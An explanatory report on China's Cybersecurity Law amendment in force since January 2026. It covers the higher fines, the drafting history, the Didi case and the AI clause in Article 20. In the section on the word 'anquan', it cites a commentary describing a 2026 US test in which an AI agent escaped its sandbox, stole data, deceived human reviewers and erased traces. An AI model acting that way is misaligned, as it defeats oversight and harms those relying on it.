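# China's Amended Cybersecurity Law: The Artificial Intelligence Clause and the Higher Fines in Force since January 2026

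## The Cybersecurity Law before it was amended

China's Cybersecurity Law is the country's basic statute on the security of computer networks. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, with a new article on artificial intelligence, fines of up to 10 million yuan (RMB), or about US$1.4 million, and a wider reach over people and companies abroad. The Library of Congress notes in *China* (2026) that this was the first change to the law since it came into force in June 2017.

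The amendment left most of the 2016 text unchanged. The duties described below still bind companies, although many article numbers have shifted by one or two. This section uses the 2016 numbers.

### How Chinese legal rules rank

The Cybersecurity Law is a statute, the highest kind of rule below the constitution. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), only the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee can pass statutes. The full Congress, which meets once a year, passes the basic laws on crime, civil matters and state institutions. The Standing Committee passes most other statutes between sessions. It passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and amended it in October 2025.

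The regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank just below statutes and are signed by the premier. Departmental rules, which ministries and other central regulators make, rank below those regulations. A departmental rule may only carry out what a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order already provides. Without such a basis, a ministry cannot use a rule to add to people's duties, reduce their rights or expand its own powers, and it can set only small fines on its own authority. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services are a departmental rule, so regulators can punish a breach of them heavily only if a statute provides the penalty. If the statute's fines are low, regulators cannot raise them by making more detailed rules.

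Standards are technical documents on subjects such as how a bank should classify its data. Government departments organise their drafting, and most are voluntary. In the China chapter of Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the law firm Fangda Partners still advises companies to treat them as a reference point for compliance. Some national standards contain mandatory requirements, which anyone who builds or runs a network in China must meet.

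Chinese practitioners sum up the field as "three laws plus two regulations". The laws are the Cybersecurity Law and, both from 2021, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The State Council issued the two regulations, one on network data and one on critical infrastructure.

### What the 2016 law required

The Standing Committee passed the law on 7 November 2016, after three readings that began in June 2015. According to *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025), from the newsletter Geopolitechs, it was China's first comprehensive legislation on cyberspace. It brought together matters that many countries handle separately: technical security, personal data, the supply chain of sensitive industries and control over what people publish online.

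Most of the Cybersecurity Law's duties fall on the "network operator". DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018), an English translation from a Stanford University project, defines the term as network owners, managers and service providers. A network is any system of computers or other terminals that collects, stores, transmits or processes information according to set rules. The definition therefore covers any company with an office network and a website, which includes nearly every company in China.

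Every network operator must write internal security rules, name a person responsible for them, guard against viruses and intrusions, keep network logs for at least six months, and classify, back up and encrypt its data (Article 21). It must also have an emergency plan and report security incidents to the authorities (Article 25). Companies that provide internet access, phone lines, publishing or messaging must check their users' real identities. All operators must give the police and the state security services technical help with investigations.

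The graded protection scheme, which lawyers writing in English usually call the Multi-Level Protection Scheme or MLPS, determines how much security a system needs. The scheme is older than the law and dates to 2007, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling. It sorts information systems into five levels by how much harm damage or an attack would do to national security, social order and the economy. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities* (2020), a translation of official guidance with commentary, describes the procedure. The operator grades each of its own systems based on what the system does, whom it serves and what data it handles. For systems at level 2 or above, the operator files the grading with the police, who check it and issue a certificate. From level 3, it must also hire an approved outside assessor to test the system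 every year, and a new system at that level must pass before it can start operating. Levels 4 and 5 are mainly for government and military networks.

Chambers reports that in 2025 every operator with a system at level 2 or above had to update its filing between 8 March and 30 November, and also had to complete a questionnaire on what data it held and what it sent across the border.

Operators of critical information infrastructure have further duties. The term covers networks in fields such as communications, power, transport, water, finance and e-government that might seriously endanger national security or the public if they were destroyed, failed or leaked data. Each industry's regulator sets the criteria, designates the systems and notifies their operators. A designated operator must set up a dedicated security department, run background checks on its head and on staff in key posts, keep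 disaster backups of important systems, hold emergency drills, and inspect its security at least once a year and report the results. If the operator wants to buy network products or services that might affect national security, the government must review the purchase.

Article 37 imposed the requirement that foreign governments and companies have complained about most. Critical infrastructure operators must store the personal information and "important data" they gather in mainland China on the mainland. Important data is, roughly, data whose leak or misuse could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. An operator with a real business need to send either kind of data abroad must first pass a security assessment. Apple complied by investing in a data centre in Guizhou province for its Chinese customers' iCloud data. US officials argued that the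 requirement hampers global data flows, and the US Chamber of Commerce argued that such restrictions do little for security while raising barriers for any industry that moves data across borders, as Geopolitechs recounts. Critics also found the requirement vague, because a multinational could not easily tell in advance whether reviewers would allow a routine transfer.

The law's other controversial part concerns content. Article 12 bans a long list of online activities, including inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, spreading violent or obscene material, making up false information that disrupts the economic or social order, and infringing other people's reputation, privacy or intellectual property. Article 47 makes network operators responsible for policing their users. An operator that discovers prohibited information must stop its transmission at once,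 delete it or take similar measures, prevent it from spreading, keep a record and report to the authorities. Regulators who find such material can order the operator to remove it, and can have material from outside the mainland blocked.

### Who enforces it

Under Article 8, the Cyberspace Administration of China plans and coordinates cybersecurity work, while the telecommunications ministry, the police and other departments supervise within their own fields. In practice, their powers overlap.

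DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces the Cyberspace Administration's origins to the Communist Party's propaganda system. The State Council set it up in 2011 as an office to supervise online content, then reorganised it in 2014 and gave it its present English name. Since 2018 it has formally been under the Party's Central Committee, as one institution with a Party name and a state name. On the Party side, it is the executive arm of a commission that Xi Jinping chairs, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*. It writes rules, grants licences and imposes fines much as a ministry would, but does not publish its internal structure, its budget or the yearly disclosure report that the State Council expects of administrative agencies. In 2022 there was some doubt whether its rules counted as departmental rules. The Legislation Law,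 as amended in 2023, allows "bodies prescribed by law" to make such rules, which probably includes the Cyberspace Administration.

According to Fangda's lawyers in Chambers, the Cyberspace Administration of China usually relies on informal inquiries, private talks, on-site inspections and orders to fix problems, and only occasionally imposes formal penalties. Police cybersecurity branches inspect companies, run the graded protection scheme and can detain people. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms and industrial firms. The central bank and the financial regulator oversee banks, the securities commission oversees brokers, and the market regulator handles consumer and competition matters.

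The police and the Cyberspace Administration competed for the lead for years. The drafters of the 2016 law meant the Cyberspace Administration to oversee critical infrastructure with the industry regulators, but the Ministry of Public Security never accepted a subordinate role. Graham Webster and Paul Triolo, writing for DigiChina, read the 2020 guidance as a sign that the ministry had largely won the lead role in overseeing critical infrastructure, while the Cyberspace Administration kept the security reviews of purchases. The ministry has since sought broader powers. MLex's *China proposes broader police cybersecurity checks in draft revamp* (2025) reports a December 2025 draft that would extend police inspections to anyone who processes data or personal information and add algorithmic recommendation systems to what officers check.

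### The old fines, and how 2021 overtook them

The fines were small for a law with such broad duties. An ordinary network operator that neglected its security duties first received a warning and an order to correct the problem. The authorities could fine it only if it refused or if the neglect had harmed network security, and the fine ranged from RMB 10,000 to RMB 100,000 (Article 59). The range for a critical infrastructure operator was RMB 100,000 to RMB 1 million. The Library of Congress puts the two maximums at about US$14,300 and US$143,000.

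The maximum fine for failures over content was RMB 500,000, again only where the operator refused to correct the failure or the circumstances were serious (Article 68). The same maximum applied to an operator that ignored a regulator's order to delete something, and to a critical infrastructure operator that stored data abroad in breach of Article 37. A few articles set fines as multiples instead of fixed sums. An operator that misused personal information could be fined up to ten times what it gained from the misuse, and one that used network products without the required security review could be fined up to ten times the purchase price. RMB 1 million was the highest fixed sum under the old law, but fines set as multiples had no fixed upper limit and could exceed it.

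Local police used a more detailed scale. The Beijing Public Security Bureau's penalty guidelines, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, split each range into brackets. An ordinary operator whose refusal to meet its security duties led to a data leak faced a fine of RMB 10,000 to RMB 50,000. The upper bracket, RMB 50,000 to RMB 100,000, was for cases such as the leak of state secrets or important national data. That is a very low fine for leaking state secrets, even allowing for other statutes that might apply. For illegal content, the brackets depended on the number of files, posts, recipients and clicks. Fines for 20 to 40 illegal audio or video files were RMB 100,000 to RMB 200,000. The top bracket, RMB 400,000 to RMB 500,000, applied to more than 80 such files or to a single item inciting subversion.

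In serious content cases, regulators could also suspend a business, close its website or revoke its licence, and for a large platform these sanctions surely mattered more than a fine. The article on basic security duties, however, provided only for the warning and the fine.

Two more statutes took effect in 2021. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in force since 1 September, governs the handling of all data, on paper as well as online. Authorities can fine a company that breaks its basic security duties up to RMB 500,000 along with the first warning, and up to RMB 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or a large leak follows. The maximum is RMB 10 million for breaking the rules on "core data", the small class of data that bears on national security and the lifelines of the economy. The Personal Information Protection Law,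 in force since 1 November 2021, allows provincial or national authorities to impose fines of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.

| Statute and breach | Maximum for the company | Maximum for a responsible manager |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (2016 text): ordinary operator neglects security | RMB 100,000 | RMB 50,000 |
| Cybersecurity Law (2016 text): critical infrastructure operator neglects security | RMB 1 million | RMB 100,000 |
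| Cybersecurity Law (2016 text): operator leaves banned content up | RMB 500,000 | RMB 100,000 |
| Data Security Law: security failure with serious consequences | RMB 2 million | RMB 200,000 |
| Data Security Law: breach of core data rules | RMB 10 million | none in the same clause |
| Personal Information Protection Law: serious breach | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover | RMB 1 million |

The mismatch was awkward because one event can breach all three statutes. If an ordinary retailer left a server unprotected and thieves copied its customer records, it could be fined at most RMB 100,000 under the Cybersecurity Law for neglecting network security. The fine for losing the personal information, if the loss was serious, could reach RMB 50 million, or more for a firm with a large turnover.

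The case of Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, shows the size of the gap. Didi raised US$4.4 billion on the New York stock exchange at the end of June 2021, reportedly after the Cyberspace Administration had asked it to wait. Two days later the regulator opened its first cybersecurity review, barred Didi from registering new users, and soon had its apps removed from Chinese app stores. After a year-long investigation, the regulator fined the company RMB 8.026 billion and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Liu Qing, RMB 1 million each, according to the translation in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022). The regulator counted 16 violations and about 64.7 billion pieces of unlawfully handled personal information, including 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data and nearly 12 million screenshots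 from users' phone photo albums.

The regulator cited all three statutes without dividing the fine among them, and it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. Still, the amounts leave little doubt that the fine was based on the Personal Information Protection Law. At RMB 8.026 billion, it was some 80,000 times the Cybersecurity Law's old maximum for an ordinary network operator and about 800 times the top fixed fine in the Data Security Law. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 5% of turnover, which would reach that amount for a company with yearly sales of around RMB 160 billion or more. The personal fines of RMB 1 million also match that law's maximum for a manager. The Cybersecurity Law then allowed a tenth of that for a manager whose company had mishandled personal information. Chinese statutes do not normally apply to past conduct, and the Personal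 Information Protection Law was less than nine months old when Didi was fined. But the regulator stressed that Didi's violations had begun in June 2015 and were still going on, which brought them within the newer law.

The Didi case is a poor guide to ordinary enforcement because the regulator called the penalty "special" and DigiChina suspected that the motive was more political than technical. The case still shows how much the size of a fine depended on whether personal information was involved. The Personal Information Protection Law would not have applied if neglect had taken down a payment network for a day without any data loss, or if a platform had left thousands of banned posts online. Regulators could then have imposed fines of at most RMB 1 million and RMB 500,000, respectively. In September 2022, less than two months after the Didi decision, the Cyberspace Administration published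 its first proposal to amend the Cybersecurity Law.

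## How the amendment was drafted, 2022 to October 2025

The Cyberspace Administration published two drafts of the amendment, in September 2022 and March 2025. The Standing Committee read the bill twice, in September and October 2025, and passed it on 28 October. The drafters worked on penalties for almost all of that time, and the article on artificial intelligence was added during the last seven weeks.

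### The 2022 draft

The first public consultation ran from 12 to 29 September 2022, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a page on NPC Observer, a website that tracks China's legislature. The regulator's stated purpose was "modifying and improving the legal responsibilities" for breaches of the law, as translated by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*.

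In practice this meant adopting the penalties of the Personal Information Protection Law. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, compared the draft with the law then in force. The draft applied one scale of penalties to breaches of security duties by ordinary operators and critical infrastructure operators. If an operator refused to correct a failing, or the violation was severe, regulators could fine it up to RMB 1 million. In "particularly serious" circumstances, a provincial or national authority could fine it between RMB 1 million and RMB 50 million, or up to 5% of its previous year's turnover. The authority could also fine the managers responsible up to RMB 1 million each and bar them from serving as directors, senior executives or heads of network security.

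For a company with yearly sales of RMB 10 billion, 5% is RMB 500 million. Under the 2022 draft, a network failure that exposed no personal information could have led to a fine on the scale of Didi's.

Duan and colleagues describe one other fine that the draft based on turnover. A critical infrastructure operator that used products without the required security review could be fined up to 5% of turnover, as an alternative to the existing multiple of the purchase price. The draft also created a penalty for selling key network equipment that had not passed security certification, which the 2016 law prohibited without setting a fine. It replaced the Cybersecurity Law's own fines for misusing personal information and for storing or sending critical infrastructure data abroad with referrals to other statutes, which every later draft kept.

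### The lower maximum of 2025

The Cyberspace Administration never finalised the 2022 text. It kept developing its data rules instead, as Fan and Zhou recount in *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments*, and the State Council's regulations on network data took effect in January 2025. The Standing Committee had put the amendment on its legislative plan for 2024 but held no reading that year.

On 28 March 2025 the regulator published a second draft and took comments until 27 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Second Draft)* (2025). The draft set the highest fine at RMB 10 million and dropped fines based on a percentage of turnover. Fan and Zhou describe the new tiers. General violations of security duties carried fines of up to RMB 500,000 for an ordinary operator and RMB 1 million for a critical infrastructure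 operator. Severe violations carried RMB 500,000 to RMB 2 million, and violations that significantly impaired critical infrastructure carried up to RMB 10 million. Operators that failed to deal with banned content also faced fines of up to RMB 10 million in the worst cases.

The redraft also changed what triggers a heavy fine. The 2022 text relied on the phrase "particularly serious circumstances", which gives the official applying it wide discretion. The 2025 text named consequences, including massive data leaks and critical infrastructure losing part of its function, as the law firm Hunton noted in *China Regulator Proposes Amendments to Cybersecurity Law* (2025). A new article on leniency let regulators reduce or waive the penalty for an operator that promptly corrected a minor breach or undid the harm.

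| Text | Highest fine on a company for neglecting network security | Article on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 law | RMB 100,000; RMB 1 million for critical infrastructure | No |
| Cyberspace Administration draft, September 2022 | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover | No |
| Cyberspace Administration draft, March 2025 | RMB 10 million | No |
| First reading, September 2025 | RMB 10 million | No |
| Second reading and adopted text, October 2025 | RMB 10 million | Yes |

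The main public accounts of the amendment do not explain why the maximum fine fell by four fifths. When the bill reached the Standing Committee, Wang Ruihe, a deputy director of its Legislative Affairs Commission, spoke of the need to "increase penalties for certain illegal activities", according to China Daily's *High penalties suggested for data breaches* (2025). His description is accurate relative to the 2016 law. The legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, which reviews bills between readings, compared its text only with the first-reading draft, which already set the maximum at RMB 10 million. Fan and Zhou compared the March draft with the law in force.

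The figures suggest that the drafters had switched to the Data Security Law as their model. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *China Proposes Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law* (2025), described the March draft as an attempt to align penalties with both of the 2021 statutes. But the draft's main tiers of RMB 500,000, RMB 2 million and RMB 10 million match the maximum fines in the Data Security Law, while the Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to RMB 50 million or a share of turnover. One plausible reason for the switch is that the Data Security Law also punishes security failures as such, whereas the heavier fines were written for harm to people whose information a company had mishandled. Regulators could still use those heavier fines when a breach involved personal information, but the 2022 draft had also allowed this, so it cannot by itself explain the reduction.

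Large companies gained most from the change. For the company with sales of RMB 10 billion, the maximum fine for a security failure fell from RMB 500 million in the 2022 draft to RMB 10 million in the redraft, or 0.1% of its sales. For a company with sales of RMB 50 million, the maximum fell from a full year's sales to a fifth of that, which is still a severe punishment for a small firm.

### The first reading

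The Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee and sets its agenda, formally proposed the bill. On 26 August 2025, the council, chaired by Zhao Leji, scheduled it for the session of 8 to 12 September, according to MLex's *China's top legislature to review cybersecurity law amendment in September* (2025).

MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025) describes the text that members received as mirroring the regulator's March draft. Wang Ruihe said it was needed because network intrusions, cyberattacks and the spread of illegal information were frequent, and because the law had to fit with newer legislation. China Daily's account of the session covers fines for data leaks and banned content, the personal liability of managers, data sent abroad and the leniency article, but does not mention AI.

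The legislature then opened the draft for public comment from 12 September to 11 October. It received 162 comments from 108 individuals, organisations and local liaison offices, according to MLex's *China's top legislature plans AI safety framework in overhaul of Cybersecurity Law* (2025). That is few for a law that binds almost every company in the country, though the Legislative Affairs Commission also sent the draft directly to provincial legislatures, central departments and research institutions.

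### How artificial intelligence got into the bill

The Constitution and Law Committee presented the AI clause as a response to this consultation. In its report of 24 October, which Geopolitechs translates in full, the committee wrote that some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public wanted the law to address the rapid development of AI, with support for innovation and infrastructure and better prevention of risks. The committee therefore recommended a new article.

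The earlier drafts support the committee's account of when the clause was added. The March changes were all in Chapter Six, on legal liability, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards and regulation. The September draft repeated them in substance, so the clause was added between the first reading on 8 September and the second on 24 October. The committee met twice on the bill in that period, on 28 September, with Cyberspace Administration officials present, and on 15 October. Its report does not break down the requests by source, so it does not show whether they came mainly from the public, from provincial governments or from inside the legislature.

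The version of the bill that was open for comment had no AI clause. Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission, announced the clause at a press conference on 23 October, 12 days after the comment period closed and five days before the vote.

Wang's reasons were that AI is a strategic technology driving a new wave of industrial change and that it also brings new risks. In An's report for the news service Yicai, *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*, Wang said that technologies such as AI had created new challenges and that cybercrime was taking new forms. The research firm China Policy's summary of the spokesperson's remarks also includes an appeal to Xi Jinping's instructions on steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

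In CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025), Wang, the spokesperson, called the clause a "provision of principle" (原则性规定) on AI safety and development. Wang did not present it as a set of rules for companies, and it lists things for the state to support, build, improve and supervise. Hao Ping, a member of the Standing Committee, wanted a legislative framework to ensure that AI meets security standards, with forward-looking assessments and continuous monitoring, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law, highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The clause mentions risk monitoring and assessment but leaves the framework to later legislation.

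Use of generative AI was growing very fast at the time. China had 515 million users in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier, according to official figures in Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025). The Communist Party was also setting its priorities for the next five years, and the legislature timed its October session to open immediately after a plenum of the Party's Central Committee, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch*. The plenum's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for stronger governance of AI and better laws on it. The Party published them on 28 October, the day of the vote. The published recommendations cannot have prompted the clause, because the legislative committee reviewing the bill had finished its two meetings on it before the plenum ended. But the committee's members may well have known what was coming, since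 the Party circulates such documents in draft.

The wording changed once more before the vote. The version of 24 October had the state "innovate and enhance" the supervision of AI safety, but the adopted text mentions only strengthening it. The adopted text promotes the "application" of AI as well as its development, and it has a second paragraph, on using AI to protect networks. Most of that paragraph came from Article 18 of the 2016 law, which committed the state to supporting new methods of managing cybersecurity and using new network technologies for protection. The Standing Committee moved that sentence to Article 20 and added a reference to AI. These changes probably came through a further committee report on revisions, which NPC Observer dates to 27 October. Some English commentary, including the introduction to Geopolitechs' own translation, quotes the earlier wording as the law.

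### The other late additions

The committee added two more provisions between the readings. One became Article 3, which requires cybersecurity work to follow the leadership of the Communist Party, apply the "holistic view of national security", coordinate development with security, and help make China a "cyber power". The holistic view is Xi's doctrine that national security includes the economy, technology and culture as well as defence. "Cyber power" is his term for a country that is strong in internet technology and can protect its own networks.

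The committee explained that some Standing Committee members had asked for Xi's thinking on the subject to appear in the law. Article 3 writes an existing arrangement into the statute, since the Cyberspace Administration already answered to the Party. It gives companies no specific duty and carries no penalty of its own. It was in keeping with two other statutes passed the same day, which gave Party organisations a larger formal role in village and urban neighbourhood committees, as *October 2025*, an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter, describes (Changhao, 2025).

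The other addition, a sentence in what is now Article 42, requires network operators that handle personal information to comply with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law as well as the Cybersecurity Law. The first two already applied to these operators, but the new sentence makes the connection explicit. It also matches the penalty chapter, which refers most breaches involving personal information to other statutes for punishment.

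The committee also raised the maximum fine for selling uncertified network equipment from three times the seller's illegal gains in the March draft to five times in the adopted text. In serious cases regulators can now also suspend the seller's business or revoke its licence. The committee recommended striking the word "may" from a clause on suspending businesses, closing websites and revoking licences, which would make these penalties mandatory. It also clarified that the police punish people who steal or sell personal information when the offence falls short of a crime.

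### A "small incision"

Wang Xiang described the revision of the liability rules as a "small incision" (小切口), a phrase Chinese legislators use for narrow lawmaking aimed at a specific problem. China Policy translates it as a "piecemeal approach". The legislature changed only the articles it considered most out of date. Ten of the 14 points in the decision of 28 October revise the chapter on legal liability. The other four add Article 3, the AI clause and the sentence on personal information, and delete the old sentence from Article 18.

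Greenberg Traurig points out that this approach left network operators' duties unchanged. A company must still keep the same logs, file the same security gradings and remove the same banned content, but it pays a higher fine if it fails. The amendment did not address foreign companies' complaints about the data storage rules, because it changed only the penalties for breaking them. A full revision could have dealt with such complaints, but it would have reopened the whole statute to argument. The narrower bill passed after two readings, one fewer than the original law.

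The Standing Committee adopted the amendment on 28 October 2025, at the end of a five-day session, and the president signed the order promulgating it the same day. NPC Observer lists no tally for the vote; the 2016 law passed by 154 votes to none, with one abstention. Changhao calls the amendment's AI clause China's first statutory provision on AI governance.

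## What the AI clause says and whether it binds companies

Both sentences of Article 20 have "the state" (国家) as their subject and list what it will do about artificial intelligence. Lawyers who advise companies disagree about whether the article also requires anything of their clients, but the wording better supports the view that it does not.

### The text, phrase by phrase

*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a full English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses five verbs in the first sentence of the AI clause. The first verb says that the state "supports" basic theoretical research in AI and the development of "key technologies such as algorithms". "Such as" translates 等, a character that leaves a list open, so officials could count other technologies as key without changing the law.

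Next, the state "advances" the building of infrastructure such as training data and computing power. Training data is treated here like data centres, as something the country needs more of. The sentence sets no conditions on where the data comes from or whether anyone consented to its use. In *统筹发展和安全 立法积极回应技术变革*, an article in the newspaper Legal Daily, Fang Yu (2026), a vice-chair of the data security committee of the Internet Society of China, describes the infrastructure phrase as a guarantee of resources.

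The state also "improves AI ethical norms". The verb, 完善, implies that norms already exist and need completing. The article does not specify who should write them or whether they should be binding.

The fourth verb, "strengthens", applies to risk monitoring, risk assessment and supervision, the article's only phrase about control. The article does not specify which AI systems or risks it covers, who should carry out the assessments, or what happens to a system that does badly.

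Finally, the state "promotes the application and healthy development of AI". "Healthy development" is a stock phrase in Chinese legislation, and Article 1 of the same law applies it to the digital economy in general. According to Caixin Global (2025), the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred only to advancing legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI.

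Most of the sentence is about research, infrastructure and wider use. The Library of Congress reflects that emphasis in its summary of Article 20, but it mentions only the supportive parts. Leaving out ethics and supervision makes the article sound more one-sided than it is.

Under the second sentence, the state supports new approaches to managing cybersecurity and the use of "AI and other new technologies" to improve network protection. A bank that prefers conventional defences does not breach this sentence. Its security duties are in Article 23, which requires measures against viruses and intrusions but does not prescribe AI.

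Parts of Article 20 go beyond the law's stated scope. Article 2 confines the law to building, running, maintaining and using networks in mainland China, and to supervising cybersecurity. Article 20 also promises to support work unrelated to these activities, such as a mathematician's research on learning theory. The promise is probably in this law because the legislature had the Cybersecurity Law open for amendment in 2025 but had no AI bill before it.

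### One Chinese word for safety and security

Translators disagree most about 安全监管 (*anquan jianguan*), the supervision that the state is to strengthen. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese drafter does not have to choose between them. In English writing on AI, safety usually means preventing harm from the system itself, for example when it malfunctions, helps someone do something dangerous or escapes its operators' control. Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, or a country from its enemies.

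The Chinese word *anquan* ordinarily covers both "security" and "safety". Article 59 of the Cybersecurity Law, which deals with network incidents that lead to emergencies or industrial accidents, uses it three times in one sentence. CSET translates these as "cybersecurity incidents", "production safety accidents" and the Law on Work Safety.

CSET, Greenberg Traurig and the translator David Cowhig translate the phrase in Article 20 as "security supervision". Geopolitechs has "safety supervision", and Inside Privacy has "safety oversight". China's official English is also inconsistent. Xinhua reported that the October draft provided for "stronger security risk monitoring, and enhanced AI safety regulations", translating the same Chinese word as both "security" and "safety". The legislature's spokesperson announced the clause at a press conference on 23 October. Xinhua covered the event under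 the headline *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025), while China Daily's *Nation to update cyber law to strengthen AI oversight* (2025) referred to AI "security risks".

The Chinese word *anquan* in the first sentence of Article 20 can be read as either "safety" or "security". Readers of the "safety" versions might conclude that China has written concern about dangerous AI models into a statute, while readers of the "security" versions might think of hackers and state secrets. The law does not define *anquan* on its own. Article 76 defines "cybersecurity" as the ability to keep networks stable and reliable, and their data intact, confidential and available, by preventing attacks, intrusions, illegal use and accidents. Even that definition includes some of what English speakers call safety.

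Chinese legal writers use *anquan* just as broadly when they discuss AI. *全民合力守护智能时代网络安全* (2026), a commentary for Legal Daily by the legal scholar Xie Yongjiang, lists deepfake fraud, poisoned training data and stolen models among the new risks. It also describes a July 2026 test in the United States that showed an AI agent could break out of its sandbox (the sealed test environment), steal data, deceive human reviewers and destroy the traces. English-speaking specialists would class the stolen models as a security problem and the escaping agent as a safety problem. Xie treats both as network *anquan*, and the text of Article 20 gives no reason to read it more narrowly.

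Hung Ching-fu (2026), a political scientist at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, is more suspicious of the clause. Hung argues that by putting AI into this statute, the legislature made it serve national security and the regime's stability ahead of citizens' welfare. This argument relies more on the law's record of being used to control online content than on the wording of Article 20, which mentions neither content nor national security. Hung also objects that the article contains no individual rights, such as privacy, a right to know or a way to seek redress. That is true of Article 20, but other articles of the law give people some rights over their personal information, including deletion and correction, and an AI service that runs on a network has to respect them.

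### The wording of 24 October and the adopted text

The clause the Standing Committee adopted differs in several places from the version its Constitution and Law Committee had proposed four days earlier. Geopolitechs translates both versions.

| Subject | Committee's proposal, 24 October | Adopted text, 28 October |
|---|---|---|
| Research, infrastructure, ethics | State supports, promotes and improves | Same in substance |
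| Risk | "safety risk monitoring and assessment" | "risk monitoring, assessment" |
| Supervision | "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision" | strengthen "safety supervision" |
| Overall aim | "healthy development" of AI | "sound development and application" of AI |
| AI as a tool for network defence | Not in the proposed clause | Second sentence of the article |

The change from "healthy" to "sound" is only a difference in translation, since both are normal translations of 健康, the word in the adopted text. The other differences are small changes to the Chinese text itself. The proposal had *anquan* before both "risk" and "supervision", and the adopted text keeps only the second. Read literally, the adopted text lets the state monitor AI risks of any kind, including economic ones, but the drafters may simply have removed a repetition.

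The drafters may also have dropped "innovate" because the second sentence already commits the state to new methods of managing cybersecurity. The intention behind adding "application" is clearer. It makes wider use of AI an aim of the article in its own right, and the state's supervision has to coexist with that aim.

The state is the subject in both versions, so neither supports the view that companies have new duties.

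### Testing the article for a duty

Elsewhere in the law, a provision that imposes a duty on companies names who must act, usually "network operators", and uses the word 应当 ("shall"). In most cases, an article in the chapter on legal liability cites that provision by number and sets a penalty for breaching it.

Like Article 20, Article 23 begins with a task for the state, which is to implement the graded protection scheme. It then requires network operators to follow the scheme and lists their security duties. Article 20 contains no comparable requirement for network operators.

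Article 26 contains both a duty on operators and a statement of state policy, and the drafters set a fine only for breaching the duty. Its first paragraph requires operators to check their users' real identities, and its second has the state pursue a strategy for trusted online identity. Article 64 sets the fine for breaches of "the first paragraph of Article 26". The drafters left out the second paragraph because it places no duty on companies.

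No article in the liability chapter refers to Article 20, the AI clause, or to any other article in Chapter II, "Support and Promotion of Cybersecurity", which also covers standards, public education and training. Chapter II mostly concerns what the state and governments should do. Its one instruction to anyone else, that the mass media should run cybersecurity campaigns, also carries no penalty.

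Even the state's own commitments in Article 20 are weak. The Chinese text, as quoted in Zou Xuegeng's *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (2026), does not contain 应当 ("shall"), so CSET's translation, "the state supports", is closer than Geopolitechs' "the state shall support". Article 17 does use "shall" where it requires the State Council and provincial governments to increase investment in cybersecurity technology. Article 20 also names no department, sets no deadline and provides no budget, so it would be hard to show that the government had failed to carry it out.

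Two articles in the liability chapter are broad enough to raise doubt about whether Article 20, the AI clause, binds companies. Under Article 70, authorities enter "violations of this Law" in public credit records, and under Article 75 anyone who causes harm by violating the law is liable to the victim. Suppose a company releases a chatbot without assessing its risks, and a user suffers harm. The user could not base an Article 75 claim on Article 20, because Article 20 imposes no duty that the company could have breached. The claim would need another duty or the ordinary law of civil wrongs. The Supreme People's Court applied the ordinary law in its guidance of 7 September 2026 on AI disputes. According to Zou's summary, courts should generally require fault, and should consider how the AI was used, how autonomous it was and how transparent the technology was.

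An AI company is still a network operator, with the same duties on security and banned content as any other. *E法同行 向上向海｜立法有民意，反诈护民生，智能当向善* (2026), an article on the Cyberspace Administration's website (中国网信网), distinguishes the AI clause from binding duties. It credits the Cybersecurity Law with the first dedicated AI provision in a statute, but cites the State Council's regulations on network data for the obligations of companies that provide generative AI. Those regulations took effect in January 2025, a year before the AI clause (Article 20), so the obligations cannot depend on the clause.

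### Three readings of the article

Most law firms treat Article 20 as a declaration of policy. Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026) notes that the amendment sets out no AI requirements for network operators. Inside Privacy, the Covington & Burling blog, finds "strategic intent" but no mechanism to implement it. Greenberg Traurig describes the article as a set of policy and regulatory goals and considers operators' obligations unchanged.

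All three firms still expect the clause to have consequences. Latham thinks AI will matter in how officials supervise cyber and data security. Covington expects implementing regulations or technical standards, because the Cybersecurity Law is a general statute whose details usually come from other rules. Greenberg Traurig expects new policies from both local and central government. These forecasts are about what officials will do, so they are compatible with an article that imposes no obligations on companies. The legislature's spokesperson supported the same reading before the vote by calling the clause a "provision of principle".

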